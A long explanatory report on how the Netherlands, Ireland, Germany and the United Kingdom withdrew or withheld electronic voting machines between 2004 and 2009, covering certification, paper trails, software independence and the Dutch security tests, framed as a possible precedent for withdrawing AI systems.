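# Cancelled electronic voting in the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany and the United Kingdom as a precedent for withdrawing AI systems

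## Voting machines, and what withdrawing a system means

Between 2004 and 2009 the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany and the United Kingdom either stopped using electronic voting or decided not to introduce it, and kept or returned to paper ballots. Electronic voting mostly means voting machines, which are computers in polling stations that record and count votes, but some of the four countries also tried voting by internet or telephone. Electronic voting continues elsewhere. *Electronic Voting Worldwide* (2025), a survey by researchers at four Italian universities, counts 20 countries that use voting machines and 16 that let at least some citizens vote by internet.

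At first sight, the four decisions look like a precedent for withdrawing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments gave up digital systems that were good enough to run real elections after critics objected that nobody could check them. How far the resemblance goes depends on what each country stopped and on what evidence, which is hard to judge without knowing how the machines worked and why their errors were so difficult to find.

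### Counting votes without paper

The Netherlands, Ireland and Germany all bought voting machines from the Dutch manufacturer Nedap. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the German models in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*. The voter stood at a keypad covered by a printed sheet that imitated the ballot paper, pressed the key for a candidate or party, and checked the choice on a small display. A control unit on the polling staff's table unlocked the machine for one voter at a time and counted the voters. The machine's program, stored on two memory chips under a sealed cover, recorded each vote only on a removable cartridge. When the polls closed, the program added up the votes and displayed the totals, which staff could print.

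According to Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, the Dutch machines saved several copies of each vote in arbitrary order. The arbitrary order keeps anyone from matching the stored votes to the order in which people voted. The Dutch technical rules required a provable failure rate of one in a million for this storage but did not mention recounts. The extra copies protect against a failing chip, but if the program records a vote wrongly, every copy is wrong.

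Polling staff could check very little. In Germany they compared the number of votes on the display with the number of people marked off on the voter list. In the Netherlands the votes per candidate had to add up to the votes per party and to the overall total. A program that credited some of one party's votes to another would pass both checks, because the number of votes would still be right and the candidate, party and overall totals would all come from the votes as the machine had recorded them.

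With most computer systems, someone outside the system can notice a mistake. A bank customer who sees a payment she never made will complain, and the bank can look up the transaction. Elections deliberately prevent this kind of check, because the secret ballot protects voters from bribery and threats. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) explains that, for this protection to work, voters must be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to. Officials therefore have no record of who voted for whom. They also cannot settle a doubtful count by asking voters afterwards, since nobody could check the answers and some voters would have reason to lie.

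Verifiability means that someone other than the operator or maker can check that a result is right. It seems to conflict with secrecy. If all voters wrote their names on their ballots, anyone could verify the count, but no vote would be secret. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) gives this example but argues that cryptography can provide both. In the schemes it describes, encrypted ballots go on a public list, the authorities combine them and decrypt only the total, and anyone can check a mathematical proof that the total matches the list. The Nedap machines had no comparable mechanism for checking the count.

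A failure in Carteret County, North Carolina, in 2004 shows the risk of having no second record. According to *SOBA* (2011), a paper on auditing secret ballots, a programming error permanently lost more than 4,000 votes, which cast doubt on the outcome of a statewide election. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, describe what is evidently the same incident. A system that should have held 10,000 votes had room for only 3,000, some 4,400 votes disappeared, and the authorities had to re-run part of the election. Officials in Carteret County knew that votes were missing, but a machine that gives a vote to the wrong candidate leaves no gap in the totals to reveal the error.

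### Certification, paper trails and software independence

Governments that bought paperless machines relied on certification, in which an official or accredited body tests a sample and approves the type. In Germany the national metrology institute examined a sample machine, the interior ministry approved it, and the manufacturer, Nedap, declared that each machine was built identically to the sample. In the Netherlands only one institute, TNO, received the source code, and the public could see neither the code nor TNO's reports. The German ministry also refused to release the test documents, citing Nedap's company secrets.

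Even a thorough test of a sample machine does not show that the machine in the polling station runs the same program. The German machines could print checksums, short numbers computed from the program, for comparison with the approved version. But the machine's own software computed them, so an altered program could have printed the expected numbers. The approved program may also contain mistakes that the testers missed. Rivest and Wack point out that two transposed characters can create a weakness in a large program, and that finding every error in such a program is either impossible or extremely expensive.

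A paper trail avoids much of this. It is a record of each vote that the voter can check before leaving and that officials can later count by hand. Northampton County, Pennsylvania, needed one in November 2019, when its machines gave Abe Kassis, a candidate for county judge, 164 votes out of 55,000 ballots, as Schneier (2019) noted in *Election Machine Insecurity Story*. Some machines reported no votes for him. The machines had also printed each vote on paper, and CBS News' *Election Day 2019* (2019) reported that staff were counting those records by hand. Kassis had won by 26,142 votes to 25,137, according to New York Times figures repeated in The Lafayette, a college newspaper. Spotlight PA (2020) later explained that the error arose because the system had read a box of on-screen instructions as a candidate and assigned straight-party votes to it.

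A second count by the same software, with the same faulty set-up, would have produced 164 again. Counting the paper records produced a different total because the error was in how the machines assigned votes and did not affect the printed record. It was also lucky that the figure was absurd enough for staff to notice it on the night. If the fault had moved two or three votes in every hundred, it could have changed the winner of such a close race without looking odd, and only a routine hand check would have caught it.

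Rivest and Wack call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. It is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again, as they did in Northampton County. Machines with a paper trail are software-independent, as are many cryptographic systems, but paperless machines are not. The United States wrote the principle into its voluntary guidelines for voting systems in February 2021.

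Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) define the idea mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence*. Their definition uses the votes cast, *v*, the correct program, *S*, and an audit, *a*, which an election either passes or fails. In the stricter form, every election run on *v* with any altered program *S′* must either produce a result that *S* could also have produced or fail the audit. If the audit is unaffordable, or the law does not provide for it, the system is not software-independent in any useful sense. Jamroga and colleagues also noticed that the 2006 wording, read literally, would count a system that rejects every result as software-independent, so a workable definition must also limit false alarms.

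A paper record adds little if nobody checks it. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check a machine's printout and are unlikely to notice an altered vote. About three quarters of Americans voted in 2016 on systems with a paper record, yet Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had rules requiring adequate manual checks of it. They favour a risk-limiting audit, in which officials compare randomly chosen ballots with the machine count until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, a wrongly reported winner has at most a 5 per cent chance of going uncorrected, provided that the paper record is complete and intact.

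### Withdrawal, withholding and pause

"Cancelled" is too loose a word for what the four countries did. Withdrawal here means taking a system out of use after it has been put into use. The European Union's AI Act gives the word a narrower legal meaning. The Netherlands withdrew its machines in steps. Jacobs and Pieters date the first to the weeks before the November 2006 general election, when the responsible minister suspended approval of one make of machine, and the last to May 2008, when the government decided that the country would vote on paper. Germany's case was also a withdrawal, since roughly two million people had voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election.

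Ireland withheld its system, meaning that it bought and tried the machines but decided not to put them into general use. The state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports in *Termination of Major ICT Projects* that Ireland piloted the machines in some constituencies in 2002 and then bought enough for the whole country. In 2006 an official commission advised against using them until the hardware and software had been changed, and the government ended the project in April 2009.

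The British decision began as a pause, meaning a stop that is meant to end when stated conditions are met. *Electoral Pilot Schemes* (Olivier-Wright and White, 2008) reports that in August 2007 the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees elections, recommended no more trials until the government had a clear plan for changing how elections work. The Open Rights Group (2007), which campaigns on digital rights, welcomed this as a call for "a pause". The government disagreed and said it would keep seeking to hold trials. It held none in May 2008, and that October a minister, Michael Wills, said in a written answer, reproduced on the Open Rights Group's page *Michael Wills*, that it did not plan electronic voting for the 2009 elections either. The conditional pause had become withholding, without a formal decision to abandon the technology.

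All four countries had a fallback when they withdrew electronic voting. Ireland had never replaced paper ballots nationwide, and Britain kept ordinary polling stations open during its 2007 trials. The Netherlands had voted by machine on a large scale since the 1990s, so returning to paper meant more work and slower results, but people knew how to do it.

In law, a precedent is an earlier ruling that courts have to follow when the same question comes up again. The German judgment is binding in this sense, but only within Germany and for elections, and the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* (2022) notes that it does not amount to a fundamental ban on voting computers. On 1 October 2007 a Dutch district court also decertified all the Nedap machines in use, according to the National Democratic Institute's case study *Netherlands* (2013), but it was ruling on the approval of particular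 equipment. Neither judgment obliges anyone to do anything about an AI system. For AI, the four cases can only be a precedent in the everyday sense of a historical example showing that something can be done, and their force depends on how similar the circumstances are.

| Country | What was in use | Who stopped it | When | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Voting machines in general use; experiments with internet voting | The responsible minister, a district court, then the government | Autumn 2006 to May 2008 | Security tests of the machines |
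| Ireland | Voting machines piloted in 2002 and bought for national use | The government | April 2009 | An expert inquiry |
| Germany | Voting machines in parts of five states | The Federal Constitutional Court | 3 March 2009 | Constitutional reasoning, with no finding that the machines had miscounted |
| United Kingdom | Trials of machine, internet and telephone voting at local elections | The Electoral Commission advised a stop; the government then planned no further trials | August 2007 to October 2008 | Evaluations of the trial elections |

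These four countries cancelled electronic voting for more varied reasons than the usual summary, "reliability or transparency", suggests. Dutch campaigners demonstrated attacks on machines in use, while the German court objected that ordinary citizens could not check the count, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The Irish minister gave cost as the reason, and in Britain much of the criticism was about how the authorities had planned and tested the trials. Someone who thinks a government should have proof of a fault before it withdraws an AI system can cite the Dutch case, but the German case supports withdrawal without such proof.

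Summaries also become more definite over time. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that Britain would not adopt electronic voting now or in the foreseeable future, but the minister it quoted had said only that there were no plans for further trials "at this stage".

### Written programs and trained models

Voting machine software and AI models are different kinds of software. Engineers wrote the Nedap program line by line, so an inspector with the source code and enough patience could follow a key press to the instruction that adds one to a candidate's total. The makers of a modern AI model write a program that lays out the arithmetic, then run a training process that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs score well on a very large number of examples. The result is a file of numbers with no line instructing the model to refuse a certain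 request or flag a certain benefit claim, because such behaviour arises from many parameters acting together on a particular input. An inspector can confirm that the file is the one the maker approved, but cannot work out from the numbers what the model will do with an input that nobody has tried. Researchers can now trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but not enough to predict its behaviour in general, so inspectors depend largely on running the model and watching the results. Rivest and Wack thought it impossible, or at best extremely expensive, to find every error even in a large program that people had written and could read.

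## The Netherlands: security tests of machines in use

The Dutch interior ministry had never obtained the source code of the program that counted most of the country's votes, and nobody in the government had read it. This came out in April 2007 in *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting machines, an orphaned file"), the report of a two-man commission that the government had appointed after activists took some of the machines apart (Hermans and van Twist, 2007). The commission reviewed four decades of decisions and found that the ministry had never analysed how someone might attack the machines.

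### How nine in ten voters came to use machines

A 1965 law allowed machine voting, and in March 1966 thirteen municipalities used American machines for the provincial elections. Almost every machine recorded an abnormally high number of blank votes. The machines suited American elections, which have several offices on one ballot and few candidates for each, but a Dutch voter picks a single name from long party lists. TNO, the institute that later tested voting machines, then helped design a Dutch one, which Nedap built. Neither the ministry nor the Kiesraad, the council that advises the government on elections, set any requirements for how it worked inside. By the end of the 1980s, sixty municipalities had received about 1,200 machines.

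Municipalities chose the voting method, and machines saved them much work. A ballot paper in a general election can list over 600 candidates, and polling staff had to unfold each paper and find the single mark on it. The activists, officials, researchers, election observers and journalists interviewed for Duenas-Cid (2024), *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*, had been involved in the Dutch controversy and described the motives for buying machines as mainly practical. By 1998, 70 per cent of municipalities used Nedap machines, and by 2006 about 90 per cent of voters did. Amsterdam was among the last to switch. In March 2006 it introduced the NewVote, a PC with a large touchscreen, made by Sdu, the former state press.

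Officials realised around 1990 that the machines needed proper approval rules, and took seven years to produce them. TNO wrote the technical part and then tested machines against it. The 1997 requirements included button size, damp conditions and power failures. Under one clause, makers were also asked to limit accidental or intended misuse as far as was reasonable, so the two activists who later studied the Nedap machine slightly overstated the case when they complained that the requirements "say absolutely nothing about security against any kind of attack". But the rules did not cover seals, storage or transport, and municipalities were free to lend or sell their machines. The minister could withdraw approval if a machine's use led to objections that endangered the proper conduct of an election, but nobody had specified what might count as such an objection.

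The Dutch government had earlier warnings. In 1997 the responsible state secretary (a junior minister), Kohnstamm, decided against a paper trail on the grounds that the printed totals could be assumed to match the votes. A year later, after troubled local elections, he asked the Kiesraad for advice on a paper trail and on Groenendaal, a small firm whose untested software calculated the results in most municipalities. The Kiesraad dealt only with the software. In 1999 Kohnstamm's successor promised Parliament an approval procedure for it, but there was still none by 2007. When Ireland shelved its Nedap machines in 2004, Dutch officials drafted a letter to tell Parliament, but it never reached the minister.

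### What the 2006 tests showed

Amsterdam's new machines prompted a group of computer experts to start a foundation called Wij vertrouwen stemcomputers niet ("We do not trust voting computers"). Two of its members, Gonggrijp and Hengeveld, describe their work in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*. They borrowed one Nedap machine from a municipality on 23 August 2006 and bought two more from another municipality two weeks later. They also had vote cartridges, a cartridge reader and a copy of the results software, but they had neither the source code nor Nedap's consent. They worked for about a month because they wanted to publish before the general election of 22 November. Gonggrijp, Hengeveld and colleagues (2006) released a first version on 6 October.

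The testers found that anyone with brief access to a machine could replace its program. To prove this, they made a machine play chess, which the head of Groenendaal had written that he would like to see demonstrated. They also wrote an altered version of Nedap's own program that moved a share of the votes to a party of the attacker's choice. The program identified that party by name, so an attacker could install it long before the candidate lists were known. The ministry had said that fraud during manufacture made no sense because the lists did not exist yet. A trial vote on election day would not reliably expose the altered program, since an attacker could make it count correctly whenever the voting did not look like a real election.

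Getting access to the machines was not hard. On 4 October a national television programme showed the activists replacing a chip in less than five minutes, according to NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*. The programme also found about 400 of Rotterdam's machines in an old building without an alarm.

The other discovery was that radio signals from the machine's display could compromise ballot secrecy. Most electronic equipment gives off weak signals of this kind. The full name of the Christian Democrats, Christen Democratisch Appèl, contains an accented letter, and the signal changed audibly when the display showed it. Someone with a cheap receiver could therefore hear whether a voter had selected that party. This worked from a few metres away on all three machines and from up to 25 metres on one. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld thought that with some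 more work a listener could recognise every candidate, though they had not built the software for it. The domestic intelligence service, the AIVD, later confirmed the problem.

This evidence is limited because three machines are a small sample, their signals differed considerably in strength, and the two men had taken only a cursory look at the results software. Most importantly, they showed that someone could alter a result but had no evidence that anyone ever had. Nobody could check earlier elections without a paper trail, so the lack of detected fraud is only weak evidence that none occurred. Hermans and van Twist report no attempts at tampering or eavesdropping on election day in November 2006, but a chip swapped months earlier would have caused no incident that day.

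Economists looked for effects of voting machines in election results. Ter Weel (2006), in *Verbod op stemcomputer beïnvloedt Tweede Kamerverkiezingen niet*, concluded that the ban on some machines that autumn had not affected the general election. Allers and Kooreman (2007), in *Stemmachines beïnvloeden verkiezingsuitkomst niet*, found that voting machines did not affect election outcomes. These findings are evidence against a large and widespread effect, but a few hundred votes moved in one town would be very hard to detect with this method.

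The most damaging finding may have been that the Nedap machine met every Dutch legal requirement. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld compared it to a building that meets the building code and then collapses for no apparent reason, which would make people suspect the code. Their tests therefore discredited the approval of every machine that had passed under the same rules, including machines they had not tested.

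### From new seals to the end of approval

Since the summer, the ministry had been preparing a publicity campaign in reply to the activists. TNO advised against a press conference because it could not vouch for everything under the existing rules. After the television programme, the government quickly had the program chips replaced with a type that cannot be reprogrammed, had every machine sealed and asked the AIVD to measure the radio signals. Pieters, in *Combatting electoral traces*, calls the new chips a questionable remedy, since the activists had swapped the old ones rather than reprogrammed them. Shortly before the election, the national forensic institute found that, even with extra seals, someone could sometimes exchange a machine's vote memory unnoticed. The minister told Parliament about this finding in confidence, and the election went ahead.

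Leaving accents off the display was an easy way to weaken the Nedap machines' signal, which could then be detected up to about five metres away. The Sdu machine was much worse, because a listener about 40 metres away could read the voter's screen. On 30 October, three weeks before the election, minister Atzo Nicolaï suspended the Sdu machine's approval. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, put the number of rejected machines at almost 1,200. Ter Weel counted 35 municipalities that lost their machines; 24 returned to pencil and paper and 11 used a different machine. Every party present at the parliamentary debate the next day supported the decision.

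Sdu had reason to feel unfairly treated, because it was judged by a standard that had not existed when its machine was approved and that came from measurements of its competitor's product. Pieters traces how the five metres began as a description of how far the Nedap signal carried, became a "residual risk" that the minister called acceptable, and ended up as the limit for everyone. Sdu also did not know the technical details, because the AIVD worked with classified NATO standards. Over the winter Sdu tried many versions, including one with hard-to-read red letters on a green background. It won a court case that obliged the AIVD to test a few more, but none passed. Hermans and van Twist still thought the minister had acted properly, but wanted the limit written into regulations as soon as possible.

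In April 2007 they recommended repairing the system. They wanted the minister to set the security requirements, several independent institutes to translate these into tests, and voters to get a paper trail or something equivalent. Members of Parliament wanted much the same, and in a debate that June they proposed motions for a paper trail and open source code (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmachines*, 2007).

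A different commission, under Frits Korthals Altes, looked at the whole election process. Parliament had asked for it on 12 October 2006 (Bijleveld-Schouten, 2007, *Inrichting verkiezingsproces*). The commission reported on 27 September 2007 that the existing machines were not transparent or verifiable enough, and proposed dividing their work between two machines. A "vote printer" would print the voter's choice on paper, the voter would check it and put it in a ballot box, and a separate machine would count the papers after the polls closed. The commission did not want an American-style paper trail, because the electronic and paper records might disagree and the law would have to specify which one prevailed.

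Accounts differ on when and how electronic voting then ended. NDI writes that Parliament withdrew the enabling legislation in October 2007, while Duenas-Cid dates the decision to 2008. The official documents give this order:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2007 | The state secretary, Ank Bijleveld-Schouten, tells Parliament that she will revoke the approval rules |
| 1 October 2007 | The district court in Alkmaar decertifies the Nedap machines |
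| 21 October 2007 | The ministry's order takes effect: the 1997 rules end and all approvals lapse |
| 4 December 2007 | A royal decree removes voting machines from the Election Decree, with effect from February 2008 |
| May 2008 | The government decides against the vote printer and stays with paper |

Bijleveld-Schouten had meant to amend the rules, but after months of work she found that this was not feasible, as she explained in her letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2007). The new requirements would have to cover both the machines and how manufacturers developed them, which was too much for a temporary measure. All municipalities would vote on paper in the European elections of June 2009.

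The court case had started separately. In January 2007 the foundation objected to the approval of the Nedap machines, and in March it went to court, as EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007) reported. By the time the court ruled, the state secretary had announced the end of the rules. The results of earlier elections remained valid, according to Libbenga's *La Hollande abandonne les machines à voter* (2007).

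A ministerial order, *Intrekking Regeling voorwaarden en goedkeuring stemmachines 1997* (2007), ended machine voting. It withdrew the 1997 rules for approving voting machines, so from 21 October no machine had approval and the ministry could not approve another. The decree that followed, *Besluit van 4 december 2007 tot wijziging van het Kiesbesluit* (2007), also removed the power to write new rules, so that municipalities would be in no doubt. Neither step was an act of Parliament, and the decree did not change the section of the Elections Act that permits voting by means other than ballot papers. Only the decision not to build a successor dates from 2008.

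### Why secrecy gave the legal ground

The Dutch constitution requires a secret ballot, but no law required that anyone be able to verify the count. The radio signals, which threatened secrecy, were therefore a much better argument than the replaceable chips for a minister who wanted to stop a machine at short notice, or for an activist who wanted to force him to. Hermans and van Twist say the foundation's legal point about secrecy could not be ignored. Pieters adds that the secrecy argument suited both sides, since the activists wanted the machines gone and the government needed legal grounds for responding to public pressure.

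Even on secrecy, the 1997 requirements were incomplete. They protected it when the machine stored a vote but not when the voter cast one, so Nicolaï relied on the constitution. Still, the Sdu machine lost its approval within weeks of the AIVD measuring its signals. The Nedap machines stayed in use for two more elections, although the activists had shown that their software could be replaced. It took a year and two commissions before the lack of verifiability officially counted against them.

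The activists could probably have won in court without the radio signals, although one person interviewed by Duenas-Cid thought otherwise. Computable reported that the foundation's objections included untested parts, poor seals and the loss of a right of appeal. According to Libbenga, the judge found that the machines had not been adequately authorised. The order of October 2007 lists radio signals among several gaps in the rules, followed by the commissions' finding that the machines were not transparent and verifiable enough. Ballot secrecy explains the suspension of the Sdu machines in 2006 much better than the end of approval for all machines.

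In 2008 the radio problem also led the government to drop the vote printer. A German company, GBS, had worked out a public version of the five-metre limit for the government. Checking each printer would take 25 minutes and have to be repeated every two years, and one laboratory would need 50 weeks to check the 10,000 machines the country required. A prototype that met the limit weighed over 100 kilograms because of its metal case. The government's experts said that this kind of control was realistic for the military but not for elections. The Korthals Altes commission had doubted that many people would bother to eavesdrop, but the government did not want a new voting method that people would distrust from the start. Parliament also rejected a plan for polling staff to enter paper votes into machines by hand, which would have avoided the radio problem.

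### Suspected fraud and public trust

One suspected fraud from these years did involve a voting machine. After the municipal elections of March 2006, a candidate in Landerd, in the south of the country, faced a criminal case over the result. He had also operated the machine in a polling station and was suspected of misusing that position. Nobody was suspected of altering the software, so the case does not confirm what the activists demonstrated later that year.

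Most of the reported trouble did not involve machines. Dutch voters can authorise someone else to vote for them, and people sometimes go round collecting these proxies, which is illegal. Kiesraad (2008), a collection of studies on election fraud, has a chapter on such incidents in 2006 and 2007.

Most voters continued to trust the machines. Duenas-Cid cites the national election surveys, in which the share of voters with high trust in voting machines fell from 84 per cent in 2006 to 69 per cent in 2010. The government had abolished the machines by then, which may have lowered trust as much as the activists did. In 2010, 47 per cent of voters preferred machines and 24 per cent preferred paper. Asked which was more trustworthy, 27 per cent chose machines, 22 per cent chose paper and about half chose neither.

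Duenas-Cid explains this by treating trust and distrust as separate things that can exist side by side. On this view, trust is mostly passive and lasts until people see a reason to doubt, while someone has to build distrust through evidence and publicity. A small group of experts came to distrust the machines, while most voters went on trusting them and paid little attention to the argument. One interviewee said that it "wasn't a big issue" for the general public.

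Voters continued to trust the machines, which makes it hard to argue that public concern forced the decision. The pressure came from a few well-prepared activists, a television programme, Parliament and a court, and it worked because the ministry could not answer the technical questions. Municipalities, which had to organise the elections, were mostly annoyed at losing the machines. Officials feared that distrust might develop later, and this fear influenced the government when it gave up the vote printer. Voters' trust is not evidence that the machines were safe, since most voters had no way of knowing whether they were.

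### Since the return to paper

Dutch elections still used software after the return to paper ballots. The Kiesraad then had a new program called OSV developed to support counting, and *Van stembus naar uitslag* (Engberts, 2011) describes its use from local polling stations up to the central one. Officials who doubt the program can still recount the ballots.

Voting machines have not returned to the Netherlands, despite further proposals to automate more of the election process. In 2013 another government commission, led by Willibrord van Beek, recommended printed votes and electronic counting, much as Korthals Altes had. The interior ministry has also commissioned research into a ballot paper that would be easier to count, with or without electronic help, and municipalities have kept asking for machines.

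In early 2017 the government ordered a manual count for that March's parliamentary election, with no computers or even flash drives, according to David Levine in an article for the Alliance for Securing Democracy. The article links this caution to fears of interference by states such as Russia. For the March 2021 election the Kiesraad brought software back, but only to add up the votes alongside the manual count. Levine favours keeping the software because people make mistakes in long, boring counts. He would also have a sample of ballots counted by hand, large enough to confirm the result.

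The Netherlands still voted on paper in the general election of October 2025 and the municipal elections of March 2026, but paper has not prevented every kind of fraud. Gorinchem was one of the first four municipalities to use PC-based voting machines, in 1998. In March 2026, some of its polling stations reported unusually many proxy votes, and the mayor filed a police complaint alleging that people had solicited votes and forged signatures. The council voted 13 to 12 to rerun the whole election, according to DutchNews' *Gorinchem holds new election after claims of proxy vote fraud* (2026).

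## Ireland: an expert inquiry before national use

Ireland bought voting machines from the same manufacturer as the Netherlands, and they too had no paper trail. It halted their introduction before most voters had used them. In spring 2004 an official commission had nine weeks to judge whether the machines were ready for nationwide elections, and it concluded that nobody had shown they were. The government then stored them for five years before giving them up.

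### Trials and purchase

Irish voters rank the candidates in order of preference, and each constituency elects several members. A candidate who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat, and the votes above the quota pass to the next candidates on those ballots. Counting this way by hand is slow, and the environment department, which was responsible for elections, wanted quicker and more accurate counts. It also hoped electronic voting would make the country look good at information technology. The state auditor listed these aims in a first examination of the project, reprinted in the records of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2005).

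Besides the voting machines, the system included election management software, which ran on a PC at the count centre. The software set up the ballot before polling and afterwards read the machines' cartridges and counted the votes.

The tender documents of 2000 described a gradual start, with six test machines, a few hundred more for a trial and a review at the end of 2004. But the government was already aiming to introduce electronic voting at the local and European elections of 2004, and the department moved faster than this plan. It ordered 600 machines in November 2001, before it had finished testing the first six. Three constituencies voted on them at the general election of May 2002, and four more joined for a referendum that October. In early 2003 the department ordered over 6,000 more for the whole country, bringing the total to about 7,500.

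The trials suggested that the machines were convenient, but could not show whether they had recorded what voters chose, because nobody had run a paper ballot alongside them. The May 2002 results were ready within four hours of the polls closing, and 96 per cent of the 1,207 voters whom market researchers interviewed had found the machine very or quite easy to use. Election staff in all three constituencies preferred it to counting by hand.

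They did show that the screen needed changes. The department ordered the 400 machines for the referendum without these changes and later had to send them back to the factory, at an avoidable cost of €680,000. The financial case was also weak. The department estimated that the system would take twenty years to pay for itself, which was the machines' expected lifespan, and only if about 25 polls took place in that time. The finance ministry asked twice for more detail on security and reliability.

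The auditor thought such a large project should have had a more rigorous cost-benefit analysis, but found in 2004 that it had been "not unreasonable" for the department to go ahead, given the results of its tests and trials.

### The commission's nine weeks

After weeks of political controversy, the government set up a commission to address the opposition's concerns about reliability and secrecy, as The Irish Times' *Commission on Electronic Voting* recounted. It did so on 1 March 2004, when the department had already bought the machines and the vote was little more than three months away. Matthew Smith, a judge, chaired the commission. The other members were the clerks of the two houses of parliament, a former university president and the chairman of Siemens Ireland. The commission hired outside experts to do the testing.

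The commission's terms of reference did not cover a paper trail. The responsible minister, Martin Cullen, had said in February that the government "deliberately took the policy decision" to move away from paper, a remark reprinted in The Irish Times' *What they said*. A paper trail was still one of the main themes of the 162 public submissions to the commission.

In its interim report of 29 April 2004, the Commission on Electronic Voting found that much of the system worked. Its experts tested a significant sample of the machines and found that they recorded preferences accurately. The counting software gave the right results for the votes recorded in the 2002 trials. The experts also ran sample votes through this software and a second counting program developed for the commission, and found that the official software counted correctly in most situations.

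The first objection was that these tests covered too little. Various institutes and consultants had tested parts of the system for the department, with good results, but some components had never been tested, especially where one part passed data to another. No independent tester had checked the whole process from the voter's key press to the declared result. In June the system would have to separate and count votes from up to four polls held on the same day. No accredited body had certified the complete system for Irish elections.

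The software also kept changing. According to the commission's list of earlier tests, consultants had reviewed build 111 of the election management software in December 2003 and build 132 on 20 April 2004, nine days before the interim report. A change in one place can cause a fault in another, so the commission wanted a full test of every new version. But the final version for June did not yet exist, so the commission said nobody could certify its accuracy.

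A thorough review of the source code might have made up for some of the missing tests, but the commission received only the code of the counting software and did not have time to review all of it.

The commission also found an error in the counting software that could distribute surplus votes incorrectly. Its experts found it "very easy" to bypass the extra protection on the count centre's PC and overwrite the software, which in theory would give an attacker control of the count in a constituency.

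The doubts about secrecy were less serious. The machine beeped at each preference, so people nearby could tell when someone had voted for only one candidate. An insider might be able to undo the random order in which the machine stored votes. Publishing every ballot after the election was a useful check, but it could also help someone buy votes. With ten candidates, a voter who has chosen a first, second and third preference can still arrange the other seven in 5,040 ways, so a buyer could prescribe an unusual order for those seven and look for it in the published data.

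### Two statements about proof

The commission could not recommend the system for June because there was not enough proof that it would work. It stressed that its conclusion was "not based on any finding that the system will not work". Although its work was incomplete, the commission explained that it could give firm advice because advising against the system required much less proof than advising in favour of it.

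This rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a system. The commission did not argue for it at length, but it suited the circumstances. Ireland could easily vote on paper in June, although the count would be slower and there would be some embarrassment, whereas a wrong result from the new software might never be discovered. The rule would be harder to defend if there were no fallback, because rejecting the new system would then also carry a serious risk.

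The department had looked at largely the same test reports as the commission and reached the opposite conclusion. It took each good result as a reason to continue, and the auditor accepted this as reasonable. The commission asked whether the results together covered what would happen on 11 June. The two therefore disagreed mostly about how much proof was enough, and neither needed to dispute the results.

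The commission kept its demand for proof from becoming impossible to meet by listing what would satisfy it. It required a final version of the software, an independent review of all the source code, and independent tests of the whole system, including tests in parallel with another voting method. A single accredited body would also have to certify each new version. Any later change to the software would require testing the whole system again, which would make even small corrections expensive.

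Although it could not recommend a paper trail, the commission noted that the lack of one "significantly raises the standards" that other testing must meet. It also described a difficulty peculiar to Ireland, where a hand recount could disagree with the electronic count even if both were correct. Suppose the quota is 1,000 and a candidate has 1,200 votes. The 200 surplus votes go to other candidates in proportion to the next preferences, but chance decides which ballots move, and these can differ in their later preferences. A hand recount would pick different ballots, so later transfers could differ. To avoid this, Parliament would have to change the counting rules.

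According to Silicon Republic's *“Insufficient” testing sees Government delay e-voting*, campaigners saw the interim report as support for a paper trail, while the government repeated the assurance that nobody had found that the system would not work. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Bertie Ahern, told reporters, "This is a deferment", according to Irish Examiner's *E-voting delayed not abandoned, says Ahern*. Ireland voted on paper in June. The project was paused, and the commission's list set the conditions for resuming it.

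### The second report

On legal advice, the commission had withheld the details of its tests. It published them in December 2004 and called the system "effectively self-auditing", as The Irish Times' *Tests of e-voting system uncover flaws* reported. This meant that the system had no check other than itself. The government decided on further testing, and the commission's second report followed on 4 July 2006.

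This time the commission had two years. It analysed source code and examined how well the system protected votes stored on cartridges and CDs. It could recommend the voting machines, subject to further work, but not the election management software. It also reported an error in the count rules. Comparing the two methods as they stood, the commission judged paper "moderately superior overall". If the government carried out all the recommendations, however, the electronic system could become more accurate than paper and about as secret.

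Dick Roche, by then environment minister, emphasised this potential. He told the Oireachtas (2006) that many of the recommendations involved only minor changes and that the system's accuracy was "not in doubt". McCarthy, in *Time to scrap the e-voting machines after a shocking waste of money*, counted 41 recommendations for changes before anyone could use the system.

Margaret McGaley, spokesperson for the campaign group Irish Citizens for Trustworthy Evoting, listed the "further work" in EDRi's *Critical report on Irish e-voting system released* (2006). Her list included new election management software, changes to the machines and their built-in program, and testing of every component to the standard for critical systems. She also included a paper trail, though the department later treated this as an addition to the commission's recommendations. Even without the paper trail, the list goes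 well beyond minor changes.

Some security experts thought the commission had judged the voting machine too favourably. *Irish eVoting Vetoed* (Wagner, 2006), a message to a cryptography mailing list by a Berkeley computer scientist, called the recommendation "starkly at odds" with the technical findings. By its own account, the commission had not read the machine's built-in program line by line, and it had found no way for officials or voters to confirm that a machine was running the approved version. Wagner also noticed a weakness in ballot secrecy that the commission had described but not recognised. He suspected that nobody, including the commission, knew whether the machines were trustworthy.

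The commission had said the same about the whole system in 2004, and that had been enough for it to recommend against using it. In 2006 it conditionally recommended the machine, although important questions were still open. It required more analysis and testing before use, but Roche could now quote an official recommendation of the equipment on which the state had spent most of the money. Wagner's criticism looked stronger three months later, when Dutch activists replaced the program in a related Nedap model.

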